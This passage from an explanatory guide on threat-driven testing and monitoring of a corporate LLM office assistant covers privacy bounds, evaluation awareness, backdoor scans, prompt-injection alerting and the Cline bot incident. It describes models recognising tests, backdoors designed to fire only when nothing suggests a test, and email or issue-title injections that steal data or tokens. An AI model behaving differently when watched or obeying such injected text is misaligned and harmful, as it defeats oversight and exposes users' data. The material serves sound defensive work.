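and the same holds with the two sides swapped. Most practical methods also add a tiny allowance, called δ, to the right-hand side. An "outcome" can be anything that depends on the finished model, such as a particular answer to a particular question. The bound therefore covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Training software provides this guarantee by limiting how much each record can change the parameters at each step, then adding random noise. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but needs more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. The table shows what different values of ε permit, ignoring δ. The last column assumes that half the records in the attack came from the training data, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

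| ε | Highest chance of revealing a detail that the model would reveal 1 time in 10,000 without the record | Highest accuracy of an attack that guesses whether a record was in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 in 10,000 | 73.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 in 10,000 | 99.97% |

The claim that a model is differentially private means little without the value of ε. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows an attacker to identify the training records almost perfectly, although real attacks may be much less accurate.

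Attacks can also expose a false guarantee. Suppose an attack correctly flags 5% of the tuning records and wrongly flags 0.1% of other records. Ignoring sampling error and δ, ε must be at least ln(0.05/0.001), or about 3.9. A supplier who claimed an ε of 1 must have made a mistake, perhaps in the code that adds the noise.

Differential privacy normally protects one record at a time. If a customer appears in ten records, the factor for that customer is e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 when ε is 1. The team can reduce this problem by treating each customer's records as one. Differential privacy in tuning also does not prevent leaks through the assistant's file search.

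The office assistant's team did not use differential privacy, so it has no upper bound on how much the model could reveal about most of the team's records. The medical files are an exception because the team left them out of the tuning data.

### When a model recognises a test

A test supports a conclusion about real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Language models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify records of chats and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real session. Guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best.

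Models also appear to represent internally whether a prompt comes from a test or from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of prompt using a model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models studied.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Li and colleagues asked the models directly and did not measure whether they would think about the question unprompted or act differently as a result. The evidence on these points is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models sometimes stated that they were being tested, but this had little effect on what they did. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because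 the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Even partial recognition could undermine the test of R1. Suppose an improved assistant passes all 299 campaigns, but recognises 80% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only about 60 campaigns then show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, so the upper limit on its failure rate in real use rises from 1% to 5%. If it recognises every campaign, the test gives no upper limit. Recognition can also make the test overstate the failure rate, since a model may misbehave because it recognises that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

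A model's ability to recognize tests is especially useful to the attacker in T2. Pallakonda and colleagues used a date as their trigger but note that any condition the model can read from its context could work. An attacker could therefore train a model to misbehave only when nothing suggests a test. To activate that backdoor, testers would need a test that the model could not distinguish from real work.

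The team can make its tests more realistic by using the layout, timing and everyday clutter of real company email. It can also measure how easily the model recognises the tests and report that with the results, as Li and colleagues recommend. A tester with access to the model's internals can also try adjusting its internal activity until it behaves as it does with real users. Hua and colleagues, whose 2025 work *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites, did this with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. They knew in advance how that model behaved, so the adjustment was easier to check than it would be on a purchased model.

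### Evidence in place of a test

When no test can reach a threat, the team looks for other evidence or reduces the harm the threat could do.

| Substitute | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Which data and people could have affected the model | Whether any of them did, and whether the records are complete |
| Supplier evidence | What someone with more access found | Whether the supplier looked carefully and reported honestly |
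| Restricted permissions | That certain harms cannot occur, whatever the model does | Harm that the model can do within its permissions |
| Mathematical guarantees | A limit that holds for every attack covered by the assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold and the code is correct |
| Monitoring | Suspicious actions in real use | Attacks that look normal, and harm done before anyone responds |
| Signed acceptance | Who took the risk and what they knew | Everything about how the system behaves |

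Provenance records are most useful for checking whether a reported attack reached the supplier's data. They are poor at revealing a new attack, because if a respectable site contained 250 poisoned pages, the records would show only the site's name.

A supplier can sometimes run checks that its customers cannot. Pallakonda and colleagues compared how far tuning had moved the parameters of poisoned models and of clean models made with the same recipe. By their measure, the poisoned models' parameters had moved 2.2 times as far at the smaller model size and about 1.5 times as far at the larger. An outsider would need the recipe to repeat this audit, and the supplier's published description of the model may misstate that recipe. A customer could ask for an independent auditor with access to the supplier's systems, so that the supplier would at least not be checking its own model.

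Restricting permissions is the best of these options for T2 because the team can test the restrictions, even though it cannot establish that the model has no backdoor. It has already tested the approval gate with a hostile program in the model's place. The model could still give employees false answers.

A mathematical guarantee against backdoors is further off than one against privacy leaks. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the supplier prove that it followed an agreed training procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because their own attack tampers only with those. Producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training, and the buyer would have to know exactly what training to ask for. They also analyse adding random noise to a classifier's inputs. This blocks backdoors that depend on small changes to the input, but an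 attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

Monitoring can catch a backdoor when it acts, even if nobody knows the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that flagged every malicious upload in their evaluation, along with 1.73% of legitimate commands. All the uploads used the same command, so the evaluation did not measure how many other kinds of attack the monitor would catch.

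### Does a substitute merely fill an empty cell?

Some substitutes make a matrix look complete without making the system any safer. For example, someone may write "see supplier's statement" in an empty test cell, which hides the gap. To identify such substitutes, the team can ask what result would have changed its decision. It would have stopped the release if the scanner had found a trigger, the supplier's signature had failed to match, or the hostile program had got a message past the gate. But a supplier would almost certainly say that it takes security seriously whether or not it did, so that assurance should not count as evidence.

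Signed acceptance also fails this check, because it is a decision about risk and provides no evidence about the system. It is still useful, because someone with the authority to refuse has to read about the gap and take responsibility for it. A signature from an engineer who cannot delay the release is worth little. A director also cannot consent on behalf of customers whose details might leak, so the company may need to tell them or leave their records out.

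Even a good substitute provides different evidence from the missing test, so the team leaves "not tested" in the matrix, explains why the test is missing and records the substitute separately. If the team accepts the risk, it should describe the possible harm in plain words and list the events that would reopen the decision, such as a new model version, a better detector or a report of poisoning at the supplier.

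The office assistant's entries, again invented, now include a scan for backdoors:

| Threat | Not tested, and why | Substitute | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Whether busy employees would approve a malicious message that looks routine. Employees who know about a test take more care. | The gate shows the full text and final recipients and records who approved each message (R2). | An employee may approve a leak. The operations director accepts this for three months while developers work on R1. |
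| T2 | Whether the model has a backdoor. The trigger is unknown and the supplier's training is out of reach. | A scanner found no trigger. The company holds the supplier's records (R3), and the gate limits what a backdoor could send (R2). | The model may give employees false answers. The operations director accepts this for the current version only, and bars its use for payments and contracts. |
| T3 | Leaks through questions that nobody asked. The team tuned the model without differential privacy, so it has no upper bound. | The tuning data contains no medical files. | Other records may leak to people who can question the assistant. The operations director accepts this until the next tuning, when the team will try differential privacy. |

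## Monitoring after release

The office assistant failed its test of R1, so the team should expect some malicious emails to get past the filter after release. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has already found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports three new methods, together named ReLeak, for stealing data through Microsoft's assistant. The last column of the matrix, monitoring, covers how the team would notice such an attack on the live system and respond.

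### From a threat to an alert

Before a threat can trigger an alert, someone has to work out what records it would leave in the logs. According to Datadog Security Labs, engineers usually choose an attack technique, find out what records it leaves, check that they collect those records, write a detection rule and test it. A monitoring requirement also has to specify who responds and how quickly. The NIST control for alerts, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, has blanks for the signs of compromise and the people to alert. An organisation has to fill in these blanks before it has anything to check.

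The team's monitoring requirement for T1, which it calls M1, has six parts:

| Part | Choice for T1 |
|---|---|
| Observable sign | After reading an email from outside, the assistant tries to send confidential material to an outsider whom no employee chose |
| Log | One record per request, with the emails and files the assistant read, its tool calls, and the text and final recipients of each message |
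| Detection rule | The same request includes an outside email, a confidential file and a message to an outside address that the employee did not give |
| Alert | The system locks the message so that nobody can approve it, and shows the analyst the email, file and message together |
| Person | The security analyst on duty, with a named deputy |
| Time allowed | 30 minutes in working hours, with the lock in place until someone responds |

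The rule is based on what the assistant did, not on the wording of the email, so it works on attacks that look like ordinary text and on messages that summarise or translate a file. Without the lock, an employee could approve the message before the analyst had read the alert. The lock also fits NIST's advice to choose the least disruptive action that stops a suspicious event, since the assistant can carry on with other work. The 30-minute limit matters because an attacker whose first email fails can send more.

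Palantir's *Alerting Detection Strategy Framework* (2017), a template that the software company uses for its own alerts, also requires a list of blind spots and known false alarms. M1 would miss a confidential file that nobody had marked as confidential. It would also raise a false alarm when an employee typed "send her the contract" without giving an address.

Some alerts will reveal a weakness that only a supplier can fix, and the fix may take months. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim Labs told Microsoft about the EchoLeak vulnerability in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised the patch in May. The analyst therefore needs the authority to cut off the assistant's access to email or files until the weakness is fixed.

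### Ten attacks in a million requests

A more obvious monitor would scan every request for hidden instructions. Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 requests are attacks, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. On average, it flags 9.9 attacks and 9,999.9 harmless requests. The chance that an alert is real is

(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00099,

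or about 1 in 1,000. An analyst who spent five minutes on each alert would need about 834 hours to read them all. The detector is accurate, but harmless requests outnumber attacks by almost 100,000 to 1, so even 1% of them is a thousand times the number of attacks.

The team could add a second check or use a narrower rule:

| Approach | Alerts | Real attacks among them | Attacks without an alert |
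|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10,010 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| A second, independent detector with the same error rates | 110 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| A second check that removes 90% of false alarms and 31% to 44% of real attacks | About 1,006 | 5.5 to 6.8 | 3.2 to 4.5 |
| A narrower rule such as M1, in place of the detector | 22 | 2 | 8 |

The second row is too optimistic for most real systems, because two detectors that read the same text tend to make the same mistakes. The error rates in the third row come from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026). Canale simulated the security logs of a large technology company and had language models review the alerts. The review cut the analysts' work by 90% but discarded at least three of the ten attacks.

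Canale reduced these losses with a fixed policy that sends the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, so the model cannot close them. With Gemini 4 reviewing the rest, the full system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. It found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used for tuning. The simulation also had unusually complete logs, so a real company should expect worse results.

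For the last row, suppose the assistant obeys two of the ten malicious emails, and the narrower rule matches both of those requests and 20 harmless ones. Then about 1 alert in 11 is real. The rule does not flag the eight attacks that the assistant resisted, although the same attackers may try again. The team can still store the broad detector's results and search them after a real alert, for example to find other emails from the same sender.

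Real detectors of prompt injection can be much worse than the one in this example. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on 47,611 examples. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of the attacks. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, three of the detectors had to send more than 91.8% of all inputs to a language model for a second check, and the combined systems still wrongly blocked more than 40% of the harmless inputs. The harmless examples included deliberately confusing ones, so a detector might do better on everyday email.

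Attacks made up 88% of the examples in that test, which makes alarms look far more reliable than they would be in use. At its default setting, a detector called Jev caught 35% of the attacks and flagged 4.8% of the harmless inputs, so about 98% of its alarms were correct. If ten in a million requests were attacks and the error rates stayed the same, only about 1 alarm in 14,000 would be correct. A team that buys a detector should ask for its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic and use it to calculate how many alerts to expect.

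Even a false-alarm rate of 1% may be hard to achieve. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a rate of 5.7% with its full set of defences, mostly because legitimate text such as technical documentation can resemble instructions. *PVDetector* (2026) uses 100 harmless queries to set a threshold for a rate of at most 1%, but with one false alarm in 100 queries, the true rate could be as high as 4.7%.

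It is more useful to set the false-alarm limit by the number of alerts that analysts can read. Canale allows ten false alarms a day. In Canale, simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of the simulated attacks with no limit, but produced 4,640 false alarms a day. With a limit of 100 a day, they found 1%. If a million requests arrived in one day, a limit of ten would require a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector met that rate would take about 300,000 harmless requests with no false alarms.

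### Setting off the alarm on purpose

If M1 has never raised an alert, there may have been no attacks, or the alert may not work. The assistant might have stopped writing to the log, an update might have renamed a field that the rule needs, or the alerts might be going to someone who has left the company. SANS, a security training organisation, describes teams that write rules for logs that lack the fields those rules need. In one case, data was arriving and the search tool was running, but the search could never have found anything.

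Palantir's framework therefore requires engineers to trigger every alert deliberately before they put it into use. If they cannot, Palantir tells them to consider splitting the alert up, reworking it or discarding it. Alerts also need retesting after release, because logs and software change. The NIST control *SI-4(9) Testing Of Monitoring Tools And Mechanisms*, as listed on myctrl.tools, requires regular tests but lets each organisation set the frequency.

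To test M1 in the live system, a tester emails the assistant from an outside account and asks it to send an invented confidential file to an outside address that the company controls. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* uses a similar scenario, in which a user asks an agent to summarize an email that an attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends private information to the attacker's address.

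The assistant may resist the planted email and leave M1 with nothing to detect, so the team also uses the hostile program from its test of R2, which makes the forbidden tool calls every time. For each planted event, the tester checks that the log recorded it, the rule matched, the lock held and the analyst responded within 30 minutes. The analyst should not know when a test will happen, but a manager has to know, so that nobody dismisses a real attack as part of the test.

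Suppose the first planted event goes to the print room, whose address forwards everything to an outside firm, and no alert appears. The team finds that the log records the address the assistant wrote, but the rule needs the final address. They correct the log and repeat the test.

Planting one event a month shows that the alarm still works but gives little information about how often it misses attacks. To show with 95% confidence that M1 misses fewer than 5% of events like the planted ones, the team would need to plant 59 varied events and have M1 catch them all. The team should also compare the list of alerts with everything the assistant can do, since outside reviews of monitoring have found activities with no monitor assigned.

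### What monitoring adds for T2 and T3

For T2, the team can watch for actions that no request explains, such as opening payroll files while scheduling a meeting. If the supplier later discovers the trigger, the team can search the logs for it and find out what the assistant did. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Defensive Measures*, part of a MITRE model for grading security programmes, advises organisations to keep logs from varied sources long enough to detect incidents. A backdoor may stay unused for years, so keeping logs for only 30 days would be of little help.

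Monitoring is much weaker against a backdoor that gives employees false answers, because a false answer leaves the same kind of record as a true one. The team could check a random sample, but if it checked 100 of each week's 20,000 answers, a single false answer would have a 0.5% chance of being in the sample.

For T3, the team can look for people who ask about far more customers than their work requires. It should compare each person's queries with that person's normal behaviour, since a sales manager may look up hundreds of customers a week. In Canale's simulation, the system missed large data thefts that appeared in only one log until it learned what was normal for each user, table and hour.

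The team can also add invented customers to the next set of tuning data and keep them out of every file the assistant can search. If one of their phone numbers appears in an answer, it must have come from the tuning data, which would show that the assistant can leak such records. This check would not detect a real customer's details being given to someone who asked one ordinary question, and the company cannot take back a detail that someone has read.

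| Threat | Monitoring |
|---|---|
| T1 | M1 locks suspicious messages, and an analyst responds within 30 minutes. The team plants an event every month. |
| T2 | An alert covers file access and tool calls that no request explains. The team keeps logs for as long as it uses the model. Nothing reliably detects false answers. |
| T3 | An alert covers unusual numbers of questions about customers. Another will cover invented customers after the next tuning. Neither can reverse a leak. |

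### From an incident to the faulty link

When an alert turns out to be real, the team stops the attack and follows the trace links back from the event to find out why the earlier work did not prevent it. The fault they find determines the repair and the new regression test, which the team repeats after later changes to check that the fault has not returned.

| Fault | How to recognise it | Repair | New regression test |
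|---|---|---|---|
| Missing threat | No row in the matrix describes the attack | Add the threat and work through its whole row | A test of the new requirement |
| Weak requirement | The system met the requirement and the harm happened anyway | Tighten the wording and review the design against it | A case that the old wording allowed and the new wording forbids |
| Failed control | The requirement was sound, but the control did not work as designed | Fix the control | The same event against the repaired control |
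| Poor test | The test passed although the requirement did not hold | Correct the inputs, environment or oracle, and repeat other tests that relied on them | A known failure that the corrected test must report |

One incident can reveal several faults. If a control passed its test but then failed in use, for example, the team should examine the test as well as the control.

*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google turns new attacks on its email and document assistants into tests. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether they have seen it before, classify it and assign it to an owner. They then generate variants and keep some out of the detectors' training data, because a detector might learn to recognise only its training examples. Finally, they run the attacks with and without the new defence. Gavish reports that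 successful attacks have become less common but gives no figures.

Running the attack without the defence matters because a language model might resist the attack by chance. If a malicious email succeeded in 2% of attempts without the defence, the developers would need 149 attempts with the defence and no successes to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 2%.

### The Cline incident

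Cline is an AI coding tool with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers began using a bot based on Anthropic's model Claude to read problem reports on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the bot could run commands on the computer that hosted it. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker could make the bot run code by putting instructions in a report's title. The bot could not change Cline's source code, but it shared a store of temporary files with the nightly release process. An attacker could plant files there to steal the tokens (digital keys) that the developers used to publish Cline.

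Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the weakness, gives a timeline in *Clinejection* (2026). Khan reported it privately on 1 January 2026, followed up several times and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but staff deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. That version also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers.

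*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Cline describes the effect on users as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software, but Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous because it keeps running with broad access to the computer. Khan thinks the bot was the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the attacker used it.

The incident fits all four faults. Cline had restricted the bot's access to the source code, but its developers seem to have missed that a stranger could reach the publishing tokens through the shared files. Cline has since removed the bot and stopped its publishing processes from using the shared files. A regression test could plant a harmless marked file from any new bot's account and check that the file never reaches a release.

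The weak requirement concerned reports from outsiders. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises companies to give people inside and outside the company a way to report security problems. Cline had a private reporting channel and a security email address, but Khan's report went unaddressed for 39 days. Cline is now setting deadlines and arranging for staff to monitor both channels. Cline could test the new process by having someone submit a planted report and timing the response.

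The control that failed was the replacement of the npm token, and staff tested it poorly. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. On 10 February, Khan passed on an anonymous claim that the stolen tokens still worked. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. The audit was correct at the time but could not show whether the old token still worked. Cline now requires staff to check the credential itself. A regression test for this would try the old token and confirm that the registry rejects it.

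Monitoring could have given earlier warning. Khan found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly releases from 31 January to 3 February, six to nine days before the public disclosure. They included a clean-up step that stopped without output, which Khan says is extremely rare in normal use.

An outside monitor run by the security company StepSecurity flagged the unauthorised version 14 minutes after its release. Someone had published it by hand, and it lacked the usual signed record of where the software was built. Releases are few and normally look alike, so a narrow rule that checks for such differences avoids most of the base-rate problem. But Cline's corrected version came almost eight hours after the unauthorised release, so a monitoring requirement needs a time limit for the response as well as a detection rule.

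### How quickly new threats change the tests

Other companies' incidents can also reveal missing threats. MITRE's INFORM model grades how well an organisation uses such information. *From Insight to Impact* (Cunningham and Valenzuela, 2026) introduced INFORM in January 2026 as the successor to M3TID. Users had pointed out that M3TID's levels did not reflect how fast information needs to move between teams.

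The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Test & Evaluation* contains INFORM's questions about testing. One component, Test Relevance, grades how quickly an organisation updates its tests with new threat information. At the lowest level, tests use outdated threat information or none. The higher levels require updates within a month, a week or a day. Another component, Test Results, covers whether findings lead only to repairs on individual machines or also to changes in detection, system design and company policy.

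The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Measure Threat Informed Defense* bases 35% of its overall score on threat intelligence, 40% on defensive measures, and 25% on testing. An organisation with full marks for the first two and none for testing would score 75%, so the separate grades are more useful to a reader interested in tests. The weights reflect the project team's "best engineering judgment", and the Center calls the whole model a hypothesis to revise as evidence comes in.

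Test Relevance measures speed, so a high grade does not show that the tests are good. A team could reach the top level by copying a published malicious email into its fixed test set within a day, even though that email would reveal little about an attacker who adapts. For a report such as the one on ReLeak, the office assistant's team checks whether T1 already covers the attack, reproduces it in the test copy, and then adds the method to the adaptive campaigns for R1, which take longer to run. The team records the dates of the report, the first reproduction and the completed campaigns, so that any delay in the full testing is visible.

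## Recording links and enforcing them in development

The office assistant's matrix is now full, but it describes only one version of the assistant. Developers will change the filter, the supplier will release a new model, and the people who remember why a test exists will move to other jobs. To keep the matrix accurate, the team stores its links in a machine-readable form, and a program blocks a release when a link is missing or the evidence is out of date.

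### Storing the links

Nobody should change or reuse the identifier of a threat, requirement or test. Each item also needs a revision number that goes up with every edit, so that a program can detect when someone has rewritten R1.

The team keeps its threat model as text files in the same repository as the code. The file for T1 could look like this:

```
id: T1
revision: 2
risk: high
attacker_access: can send email to the company, nothing more
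attacker_aim: make the assistant send out confidential files
requirements: [R1, R2]
```

A developer who adds a tool to the assistant can then update the threat in the same merge request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it takes effect. Anyone who retrieves an old version of the code also gets the threat list that applied to it.

Tests carry their links as tags in the test code:

```
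@covers(threat="T1@2", requirement="R2@1")
def test_gate_holds_forbidden_messages():
    ...
```

The numbers after the @ signs are revisions. The tag includes the threat as well as the requirement because a test of R2 against T1 may not cover T2. Links to outside catalogues work the same way. NIST publishes its SP 800-53 controls in a machine-readable format called OSCAL, so a program can confirm that a control such as AC-06 exists in the edition the team uses.

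Some software teams already link requirements to code and tests. Duvet, an open-source tool, extracts the requirements from a written specification and reports where the code meets each one and how the team tests that code. AWS's *s2n-quic Continuous Integration* describes a networking library whose source code refers to individual requirements. *ReqToCode* (2026) proposes building the links into the code so that a program can detect when a requirement or its code changes without the other. These tools start from requirements. Automatic checks on the threat model are less developed, and *TRACE* lists a machine-checkable format for its threat models as future work.

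Test results need protection from editing. When a test finishes, the test server writes a record with the verdict, the date and a hash of each relevant file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The server then signs the record with a key that developers do not have, so nobody can turn a fail into a pass without invalidating the signature. The signature protects the record but does not show that the test was a good one.

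### The release check

Before each release, a program reads the threat files and the signed records and applies these rules:

```
for each threat with risk "high":
    if the threat has no requirement: block("no requirement")
    for each requirement of the threat:
        record = newest record with a valid signature for this pair
        if there is no record: block("no evidence")
        else if record.versions differ from release.versions:
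            block("stale evidence")
        else if record.verdict is not "pass"
                and no acceptance in force covers it: block("failed")
    for each known gap in the threat's evidence:
        if no acceptance in force covers it: block("gap not accepted")
```

`record.versions` lists only the parts of the system that the result depends on, plus the revisions of the threat and the requirement. An acceptance of residual risk expires on its end date or when a version it covers changes.

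The office assistant failed its test of R1, but the operations director has accepted the resulting risk for three months, so the check allows the release for now. After three months, the check will block the release even if the software hasn't changed, unless the assistant has since passed the test of R1 or the director has signed again. The director's acceptance of T2 covers only the current model, so if the model changes, the check will block the release immediately.

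Existing tools enforce parts of this. jamb's *CI/CD Integration* describes commands that stop a build when a link is broken or a requirement has no test. jamb only warns about suspect links, whose requirements have changed since someone last reviewed the links. A warning is easy to ignore, so the office assistant's team treats an outdated revision as stale evidence. Duvet can save a text file that lists which requirements the project covers. According to AWS Labs' *Reports*, the build fails if that list no longer matches the code, even when coverage has improved. A developer then has to submit the new list, and a reviewer can see what changed.

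The business software company SAP requires each product team to prove, before every release, that tests cover all of the product's new and existing requirements and that those tests passed. SAP built a tool to help with this because its requirements, test code and test results were in three separate systems.

A check can find a gap that nobody closes in time. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a build with 26 acceptance criteria, one of which had working code but no link to a test. The check blocked the merge, but the missing link was added only during an audit after delivery. The office assistant's team also needs to protect the check. If the developers can edit its rules, someone outside the team should have to approve each edit.

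### Which results go stale

The versions in a record determine when the team has to repeat a test. For the office assistant, they are:

| Threat | Evidence | Stale after a change to |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Email campaigns (R1) | The tuned model, standing instructions, filter, tools or settings |
| T1, T2 | Hostile program against the approval gate (R2) | The gate, tools, mail permissions or forwarding addresses |
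| T2 | Signature check and supplier's records (R3) | The purchased model or the installer |
| T2 | Backdoor scan | The purchased model or the scanner |
| T3 | Questions about the tuning records (R4) | The tuned model, standing instructions, tools or settings |

A new model from the supplier makes everything stale except the test of the approval gate, which does not depend on the model.

Editing even one sentence of the standing instructions makes the results for R1 and R4 stale, because the model reads those instructions with every email and nobody can tell from the wording how its behaviour will change. Adding a tool also makes those results stale, because the model reads the tool's description. The result for R2 becomes stale too, since the tool may open a new route out of the company.

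The team has to judge which changes to data make test results stale. The table covers new tuning data, because it produces a new tuned model. But employees also add files every day to the company folders that the assistant searches, and the team could never release anything if each new file made the results stale. The team therefore ignores ordinary additions and repeats the tests when the assistant gains access to a new kind of material, such as the contracts archive.

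If the team replaces the language model that serves as a test oracle, the old verdicts become out of date. The old campaigns remain valid, so the team can run the new oracle on the stored emails and tool calls, which takes much less work than running 299 campaigns again.

### Deciding what to rerun

For ordinary code, a tool can identify many of the requirements that a change may affect. Teamscale's *agile requirements tracing* describes a product that follows links from the changed code and lists these requirements for the reviewer. This helps little when the model changes, because the change may affect every requirement that depends on the model's behaviour.

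After every change, the office assistant's team runs its quickest tests, which are the hostile program and the fixed set of 300 malicious emails. After a change to the model, instructions, filter or tools, it also runs 29 new campaigns. If the change has raised the failure rate to 10% of campaigns, 29 campaigns have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. They can therefore reveal a bad change early, but they are too few to show that the failure rate is within R1's limit of 1%, so the team needs to run the full 299 campaigns before release.

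*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and a fresh set. It also proposes a simple measure of how much behaviour has changed:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where x is a request and g is the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. D is the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes. A high value isn't necessarily bad, since the new version may be better, but it shows the team which requests to inspect. D misses a change in what an answer says if the assistant still answers.

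Random behaviour also raises D. If the assistant refuses a certain request 10% of the time, two runs of the same version will differ 18% of the time. The team should therefore first measure D between two runs of the old version, then check whether D between the old and new versions is clearly higher.

An update can improve a model's overall accuracy while making it worse at particular tasks, according to research cited by Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) in *Test Before You Deploy*. An average score can hide such a decline, so they propose a separate threshold for each kind of risk. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format all its output correctly and commit no security violations. They concede that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that nobody has settled how many runs are enough.

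### When a supplier changes the model without notice

The office assistant's company has the model's files and can compare their hashes at any time, but a company that rents a model over the internet has only the model's name. If the supplier changes the model behind that name, the release check will still find matching versions and accept test evidence from the old model.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model suppliers disclose about such changes. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented a name that customers could use to stay on one fixed version. Other names are aliases, which the supplier can point at a newer model. For example, DeepSeek replaced the model behind "deepseek-chat" several times without changing the name. Only two suppliers published a central list of the version each alias currently pointed to.

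None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. Even keeping the model version fixed may not be enough, because a supplier can also change the hidden instructions, the safety filters or the system that decides which model handles a request. Abraham and Bucknall could examine only public information, so their results describe what suppliers disclose, not how often suppliers make changes.

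*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) directly measured changes in 189 hosted models from 10 providers, which the researchers queried every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to its next token, since these can shift before anyone notices a difference in the text. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the models. All but three involved models whose files are public, so a customer cannot assume that a host is running the published files unaltered. The researchers had no list of real changes to check against, and they ignored small shifts to avoid false alarms.

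Without such measurements, it is hard to tell whether a changed test result comes from a model update or from chance. Chishti and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change to the model, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so the single failure could be chance.

A team that rents its model should use a fixed version where the supplier offers one and give every test result an expiry date. It can also send the same small set of requests every day and rerun its tests when the answers change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) explains that this kind of monitoring has to balance false alarms, missed changes and cost. The team should read the contract first, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine suppliers had terms that could discourage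 outside testing. These precautions also apply to the office assistant if its test oracle is a rented model.

### Three measures of coverage

Suppose a larger company has 40 threats on its list. Someone asks how many of them the company has tested, and there are three possible answers:

| What the company counts | Threats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Threats with a linked test | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| Threats whose test has a result for the current version | 30 of 40 | 75% |
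| Threats whose test has been shown to fail when the control is switched off | 18 of 40 | 45% |

In this example, each group is part of the one above it. Four threats need a test, six need their tests rerun, and for another twelve nobody knows whether the test can detect a failure. A report giving only the first figure would leave out the last two problems.

To find out whether a test can detect a failure, the team switches off the control and runs the test again. With the approval gate off, the hostile program's messages should reach the test copy's mail server, and the test should fail. If it still passes, something other than the gate is stopping the messages. For example, the test server may reject all outside addresses, so the earlier pass was no evidence that the gate works.

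The same check is useful for the filter. If the assistant resists all 300 emails in the fixed set even with the filter off, the set provides no evidence that the filter works. For the filter, the team has to compare failure rates over many runs instead of looking for a single failure.

Some controls are harder to switch off. To test the decision to leave medical files out of the tuning data, the team would have to tune another copy of the model on invented medical files and see whether its questions revealed them.

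Programmers have a similar technique called mutation testing, in which they put small faults into a program and count how many the tests catch. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026) cites a test generator based on GPT-3.5. Its tests ran 61.7% of the code in five large projects but caught only 18.9% of the planted faults. Newer models probably write better tests, but a test can still run code without checking that it works correctly.

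None of the three measures shows whether the system passed. A threat counts towards all three if its test works and is current, even if the test reports a failure, as the office assistant's test of R1 does. The company should therefore report the verdicts alongside the coverage. It should also report which threats are uncovered, since the four without a test might be the most serious on the list.

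### Why links go missing

In *When Traceability Goes Awry*, Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson (2022) describe working with a large telecommunications company to find out why the quality of its products did not match the effort it put into testing. They planned to identify troublesome requirements and examine the tests for each one, but the project failed because the company had no direct links between its high-level requirements and its tests.

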